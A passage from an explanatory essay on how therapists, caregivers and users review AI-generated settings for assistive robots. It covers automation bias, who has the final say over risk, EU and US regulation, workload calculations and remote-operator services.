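| Question for the reviewer | How far away should the robot stop when she is out of her wheelchair? |

Her words matter because the trees contain only the model's interpretation of them. A reviewer who sees both can notice that she complained about speed as well as distance, and check that the speed tree deals with it. The settings in force show how urgent the case is, because the review can't wait until Monday if the robot is still rushing at her.

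The nearest acceptable version of the policy saves the reviewer from starting again, but it is also the part most likely to mislead them. A neat repair that has passed its checks resembles the AI answers with convincing sources that misled physicians. Hiding the repair until the reviewer has answered the question should help a little, but it won't solve the problem, because the physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues were misled even though they had recorded their own answers first.

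Explanations don't reliably protect people from bad AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and by about nine when the predictions came with explanations. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment with 101 radiologists in which step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made participants more likely to follow bad advice. For robots, this may be a reason to show reviewers one suggested repair and the steps behind it, instead of all ten failed candidates.

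A specific warning seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians reviewed six cases, three of them with planted errors in the AI's advice. One group saw the AI's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. It scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues. The trial tested the cues together, so the general figure may have contributed little. The case ratings were averages from three language models, which could all miss the same fault in a robot policy. If they did, a green light on a flagged policy could do more harm than showing no light.

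### Who has the final say?

Reviewers may agree about what a policy does and still disagree about whether to allow it. In the FEAST home trial, a woman with multiple sclerosis couldn't take a bite with the fork 7 centimetres away, so a researcher reduced the minimum distance to 6. A therapist might still have objected, because a sudden spasm could throw her head forward onto the fork.

The case for letting her decide is that it is her body, her home and her meal. In 1972, Robert Perske used the phrase "dignity of risk" to argue that protecting disabled people from every danger also deprives them of ordinary life. Being fed by a caregiver also carries risk, because a caregiver's hand can slip and isn't required to stay 7 centimetres from her mouth.

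The therapist's side of the argument rests on a duty of care. A therapist who approves a setting and foresees that it will injure someone may be legally and professionally responsible for the injury. She may also know things the user doesn't, such as how often spasms follow a change of medication. Some risks also fall on other people, such as a caregiver standing beside the arm.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the user understands the danger and whether she alone would bear it. If she does understand it and nobody else is at risk, the therapist's objection should be treated as advice, and the therapist should be free to record it or withhold approval. A veto would treat a disabled adult as less entitled to take risks than anyone else. But the user's consent doesn't make an untested movement safe. Neither she nor the therapist can tell from experience how accurately the arm stops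 at 6 centimetres, so somebody has to test that before she can make an informed choice.

Users with cognitive or communication impairments need more support, but they don't necessarily need someone else to decide for them. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that an adult can make a decision unless someone establishes otherwise. It requires practicable help, such as simple language or visual aids, before a person is treated as unable to decide, and it doesn't treat an unwise decision as proof of incapacity. Capacity also depends on the decision, so a man with dementia may be unable to follow a decision tree but able to choose between two approach speeds that he has just watched.

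Shankar and colleagues found that their system coped with minor speech-recognition errors from people with mildly slurred speech, but they didn't test it with people who can neither speak nor type. Some of these users communicate through eye-tracking devices or picture boards, which may give the model only a few ambiguous words. In these cases, the reviewer should see how the person gave the message as well as the transcript, and confirm its meaning with questions the person can answer with a nod or a glance.

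Caregivers can fill in much of what is missing. In *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture*, family members and caregivers use a website to enter the life history and other details of a person with dementia. A talking robot then uses these details in conversation with that person, without a caregiver having to attend every session. But if the person who entered the details later reviews the robot's behaviour, they may be checking their own mistakes. Caregivers' interests can also differ from the user's. For example, a caregiver with three other people to look after may want a feeding robot to move the fork faster than the diner would like.

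Summaries written for caregivers also need scrutiny. *MEMOR-E* (Smaili, Sadikoglu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a robot for people with Alzheimer's disease that turns results from language tests into readable summaries for caregivers. Only one of the four tests compared patients with real healthy people, and in that test the classifier identified about 74% of the patients. It separated the groups perfectly in the other three, which the researchers attribute to their use of artificial data for the healthy group. A caregiver who read only the summary could not see this difference in reliability.

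### What the law requires of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it "in a safe state". The article also names automation bias as a tendency that overseers should remain aware of. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

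As of December 2026, these duties don't yet bind the makers or users of robots that count as medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027 for AI in such regulated products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028.

Even then, the duties won't cover every assistive robot. AI in a medical device is high-risk under these rules only if an outside body must assess the device, and many devices in the lowest EU risk class don't need that. The duty in Article 26 also doesn't apply to someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A care home with a high-risk robot would have to appoint a competent overseer, but for the woman who lives alone with her kitchen robot, Article 26 would require one only if an organisation ran the robot on her behalf.

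Medical-device law mainly covers changes that the manufacturer makes. In the EU, the maker of a device that needs outside assessment must report significant planned changes to the body that certified the device, which may have to approve them first. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA can also authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new application.

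How strictly these rules apply depends on the robot and its intended use. The FDA puts simple eating and dressing aids in its lowest risk class and exempts them from clearance, but a product that uses fundamentally different technology can lose that exemption. A robot arm with a language model might well lose it. Powered leg exoskeletons are in the middle risk class and need clearance. If a company sells a robot that fetches objects for general household use, with no medical purpose, medical device law normally doesn't apply, though general product-safety law does.

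Neither the EU nor the US device rules name a profession that must review an individual user's settings. Choosing "low" instead of "medium" from a range the manufacturer has already validated is probably ordinary use of the device, but moving a safety limit from 7 centimetres to 6 looks much more like a change to the device itself. A company selling such a robot could let users, caregivers and therapists choose any validated setting when they review a flag, and refer requests outside the validated range to its own engineers.

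## Does review of failures save more work than it creates?

Automatic policy generation saves work if people save more time on policies that pass than they spend on failures and on checking the passes. No published study appears to have measured all of these times for a physically assistive robot, so the example below uses invented ones.

### A month of 100 requests

Suppose a therapist handles 100 requests a month for new robot settings. Writing settings by hand takes her 20 minutes per request, so without a language model she would spend 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. With automatic generation, she spends 3 minutes confirming each policy that passes. When the system halts, she spends 15 minutes finding out what went wrong and 20 minutes writing the settings herself.

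The two halt rates in the table come from the earlier examples with ten attempts. The rate was 7% when the model got a request right one time in five, and 49% when it did so one time in fifty.

| Minutes per month | 7% halts | 49% halts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing flags | 105 | 735 |
| Rewriting failed policies | 140 | 980 |
| Confirming passes | 279 | 153 |
| **Total** | **524** | **1,868** |
| Saved, compared with 2,000 | 1,476 | 132 |

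If h is the halt rate, T the time to write settings by hand, R the time to review a flag and C the time to confirm a pass, the time saved per request is:

$$(1-h)(T-C) - hR$$

The 20 minutes of rewriting after a halt add no work, because she would have had to write those settings anyway. A halt wastes only the 15-minute review. With these times, the system saves work as long as it halts on fewer than 53% of requests.

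At a 49% halt rate, the saving disappears if a review takes 18 minutes instead of 15, which could easily happen if the therapist has to read thirty decision trees. At a 7% halt rate, each review could take more than three and a half hours before the system took more time than it saved.

### Is it worth confirming the passes?

The totals above are too low, because some of the policies that pass are flawed and the therapist has to rewrite those too. In the earlier examples, about 16 of the 93 policies that passed were flawed at the 7% halt rate, and about 36 of the 51 at the 49% rate. The next table assumes that she finds every flawed policy among those she checks and spends 20 minutes rewriting each one.

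| Passes confirmed | 7% halts: minutes | Flawed policies left in use | 49% halts: minutes | Flawed policies left in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 844 | 0 | 2,588 | 0 |
| One in five | 365 | 13 | 1,890 | 29 |
| None | 245 | 16 | 1,715 | 36 |

When the therapist confirms properly, the system that halts on 49% of requests takes almost ten hours a month more than writing everything by hand. If the therapist stops confirming, the same system appears to save nearly five hours a month, but 36 requests end with a flawed policy. Timesheets would not show these flaws, so a manager who saw nothing else would conclude that the system had improved.

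For the better system, dropping confirmation saves 279 minutes of checking and 320 minutes of rewriting. The checking takes about 17 minutes for each flaw found, which is reasonable for a flaw that could scald someone but a lot for one that only makes the robot talk too much. A real therapist would also miss some flaws, and if she missed 30% of them, about five flawed policies would stay in use even though she had confirmed every pass.

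Spot checks remove few flaws, but they show how common flaws are. A sensible compromise would be to confirm every policy that affects handovers, hot objects or movement near the face, and to sample the rest.

The FEAST trial gives a rough check on the first column. The software refused or failed to recognise 7% of the home users' 29 requests, and got another 14% wrong without reporting a problem. These figures match the example partly by luck, since the trial was tiny and FEAST works differently.

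The trial also suggests that 100 requests may not be many. Those 29 came from six meals, nearly five per meal. At that rate, one person eating three meals a day would make about 100 requests in a week. Requests would probably become rarer once the user had settled in, but no therapist could confirm every change during the first few days, and FEAST has the diner do it instead.

### Who bears the work

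A system can reduce the therapist's work by asking the user more questions, or reduce the user's work by calling a caregiver. A company that counts only the therapist's minutes will record both as savings.

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) studied how users weigh this effort against a robot's mistakes. In a laboratory, a robot arm fed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility impairments. In the version with the least autonomy, the user chose how the fork skewered the fruit, when it approached and at what angle it reached the mouth. Three other versions each automated one of these choices, and participants tried them with and without a deliberate error. Eight more people judged the versions from videos of an actor.

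Participants in the laboratory found that the low-autonomy version took more effort than a fully autonomous one they had used earlier. But automating one of the three choices didn't reduce the effort, and participants tended to prefer making all three to making two. None of the differences between autonomy levels was statistically significant, and a study of this size could have detected only large ones.

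One possible reason is that a person who still has to answer two questions has to keep paying attention. If so, cutting a robot's questions from three to two would help little, while asking none for a whole bite might help a lot. Some of the comments fit this explanation. One man disliked going "step by step" and wanted to give a single command. Another preferred the robot to act autonomously unless something went wrong, and then to ask him how to proceed.

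On average, participants said they would tolerate errors in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and 25% of attempts to bring it to the mouth. They may be less tolerant of the 16 flawed policies in the example, because the robot in the study recovered from each error by itself on the next try, whereas a flawed policy repeats its fault at every meal until someone changes it. The researchers had also tuned the robot so that whatever the user chose would work, which made user control look more reliable than it would be at home.

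The effort of answering also depends on whether the user is alone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred to control the robot by voice when they ate alone and through a web page when they ate with someone else, and both results were statistically significant. A spoken question that is easy to answer alone may interrupt a conversation during a shared meal.

During the campus meals in a later study by Nanavati and colleagues, researchers stepped in 24 times in about 298 minutes of eating, or once every 12 minutes on average. A caregiver who had to help that often could do chores in the next room but would have to stay too close by to go to the shops.

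In the home trial, one of Jonathan Ko's caregivers saved time by doing the laundry while he fed himself with the robot. Another said that when Ko was in a rush, there was no time to set up the robot, so the caregiver fed him instead. Ko expected caregivers to do the same in future if the robot took too long to prepare, and he thought that would be reasonable. Researchers set up the robot and cut the food throughout the trial, so it doesn't show how long those tasks would take a caregiver.

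Ko said that eating with the robot took him three times as long, but that feeding himself was "weirdly empowering". He also liked the idea of taking a bite, working for half an hour and taking another without keeping anybody waiting. If only time were measured, his longer meals would count as a loss.

Some users want caregivers to stay involved. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six disabled people to design their ideal restaurant meal with a feeding robot. According to a summary by A11y Paradise, the participants pictured caregivers correcting or redirecting the robot when it made mistakes, rather than being replaced by it.

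Caregivers may have little time to review failures. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture* reports that informal caregivers of people with dementia provide an average of five hours of care a day. Spending 35 minutes on one failed policy would take more than a tenth of that time. Therapists are even scarcer in much of the world. The World Health Organization has reported that many low- and middle-income countries have fewer than ten skilled rehabilitation practitioners per million people. A service that sends every flag to a therapist couldn't operate there, even if its flags were good.

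### What deployed services report

The dementia-care deployment in *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture* is the closest example of a care service that measured how often its robot needed human help, although the robot only talks and caregivers don't review its failures. With the robot's built-in hardware, about 85% of interactions ran without a technical interruption or help from a researcher. With a separate computer attached, all of them did, though only five people used that version. The improvement came from better hardware, and the review process didn't change.

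A caregiver and a researcher stayed for safety during every session, so fewer interventions didn't free either of them to leave. Caregivers said the sessions were easier to run than ordinary conversations about old memories. But the paper doesn't report how long they spent preparing photographs and notes for the robot, so the net effect on their workload is unknown.

Companies that sell home robots have made remote operators part of the service. If 1X's humanoid robot NEO can't do a chore, the customer can schedule a company expert to guide it remotely. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal test from October 2025 in which an operator in another room controlled the robot. 1X has not specified which functions will work without help at launch, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*.

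Weave says that when its laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, needs help, a specialist takes over for 5 to 10 seconds and then hands control back (eWeek, *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*). Its newer robot, Isaac 1, also tidies rooms and makes beds, and may need remote help too. Neither Weave nor 1X appears to have published how often operators step in at customers' homes.

Weave's robot ran on its own 92% of the time at a San Francisco laundry, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Physical Intelligence (2026), which supplies the robot's control model, reported that including Weave's data in the model's early training halved the number of interventions per load. It also reported 96.4% autonomy for a warehouse packing robot over a full shift. In Seoul, a delivery robot covers 99.2% of its route alone, and a remote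 worker may watch twenty or more such robots, according to Rojas's *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (2026).

A robot that is autonomous 92% of the time needs a person for almost five minutes in every hour, or roughly 30 to 60 corrections if each takes 5 to 10 seconds. Autonomy reported as a share of the route doesn't measure how long a person is needed, because a robot can spend a long time stuck on a very short stretch of pavement. None of these percentages includes the time operators spend watching robots that turn out not to need them.

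One operator also can't safely cover as many robots as the autonomy rate suggests. If each robot needs help 8% of the time, one person could in theory serve twelve. But if the robots need help at random, at least two of the twelve will need it at once about 25% of the time. With five robots, that falls to about 5%. A feeding service would need more operators per robot than a laundry with the same autonomy rate, because a person with a fork stopped in front of their face shouldn't have to wait as long as a shirt can.

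Remote help also reduces the household's privacy, because the operator sees through the robot's cameras. New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties* suggests that this will put off some buyers. Someone who depends on a robot to eat or dress is less free to refuse remote help, and the camera may be pointing at them during these tasks.

### Reducing the load without loosening the check

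A company can always reduce reviews by lowering the pass mark, but more flawed policies will then pass. At least four other methods save time without lowering it. The table applies each one separately to the first example, where the totals are 524 and 1,868 minutes, excluding time spent rewriting flawed policies that passed. The size of each effect is an assumption.

| Change | Therapist's minutes, 7% halts | Therapist's minutes, 49% halts |
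|---|---|---|
| Clearer flags halve the review time | 472 | 1,501 |
| Batching saves 5 minutes per flag | 489 | 1,623 |
| One question to the user resolves a third of halts | 449 | 1,345 |
| Approved policies cover 30 of the 100 requests | 457 | 1,398 |

Clearer flags are the safest place to start, because they take nothing from the user. They won't save much work when the model has misunderstood the user, since the therapist still has to work out what the user meant.

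Batching flags lets the therapist open the software once to review several, and an engineer who sees the same missing speed in eight policies can correct the instructions that caused it. But if the therapist reviews flags once a week, users wait three and a half days on average, so complaints about pain or fear should be reviewed as they arrive.

**A clarifying question** saves the most in this example, partly because the table omits the user's effort. Suppose an answer takes the user one minute. If it resolves the problem, the therapist spends 3 minutes confirming the new policy instead of 35 on the failure, saving 32. If a minute of effort counts the same for both of them, the question is worthwhile when it has more than about a 3% chance of working. For a user who types with a mouth joystick and tires quickly, a minute might reasonably count ten times as much. The chance would then have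 to exceed about 31%, so a question that resolves a third of halts would barely be worth asking.

The system should therefore prompt the user only when the answer is likely to resolve the problem, for example when it has no record of which arm is weaker. It should also save the answer. Asking the man with the weak left arm once is reasonable, but asking him every time he changes a setting would shift the therapist's work onto him.

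Reusing an approved policy avoids both generating a new one and halting if it fails its checks. Ko did something similar by hand in his home trial. He began each meal by checking his saved arm positions, then adjusted them for the height of the bed, the tilt of the wheelchair or the position of the plate. He still had to check them because a position that worked in the wheelchair could be wrong in bed. A system that reuses policies should record the circumstances in which someone approved each one, and require new confirmation when the user's abilities, equipment or surroundings have changed.
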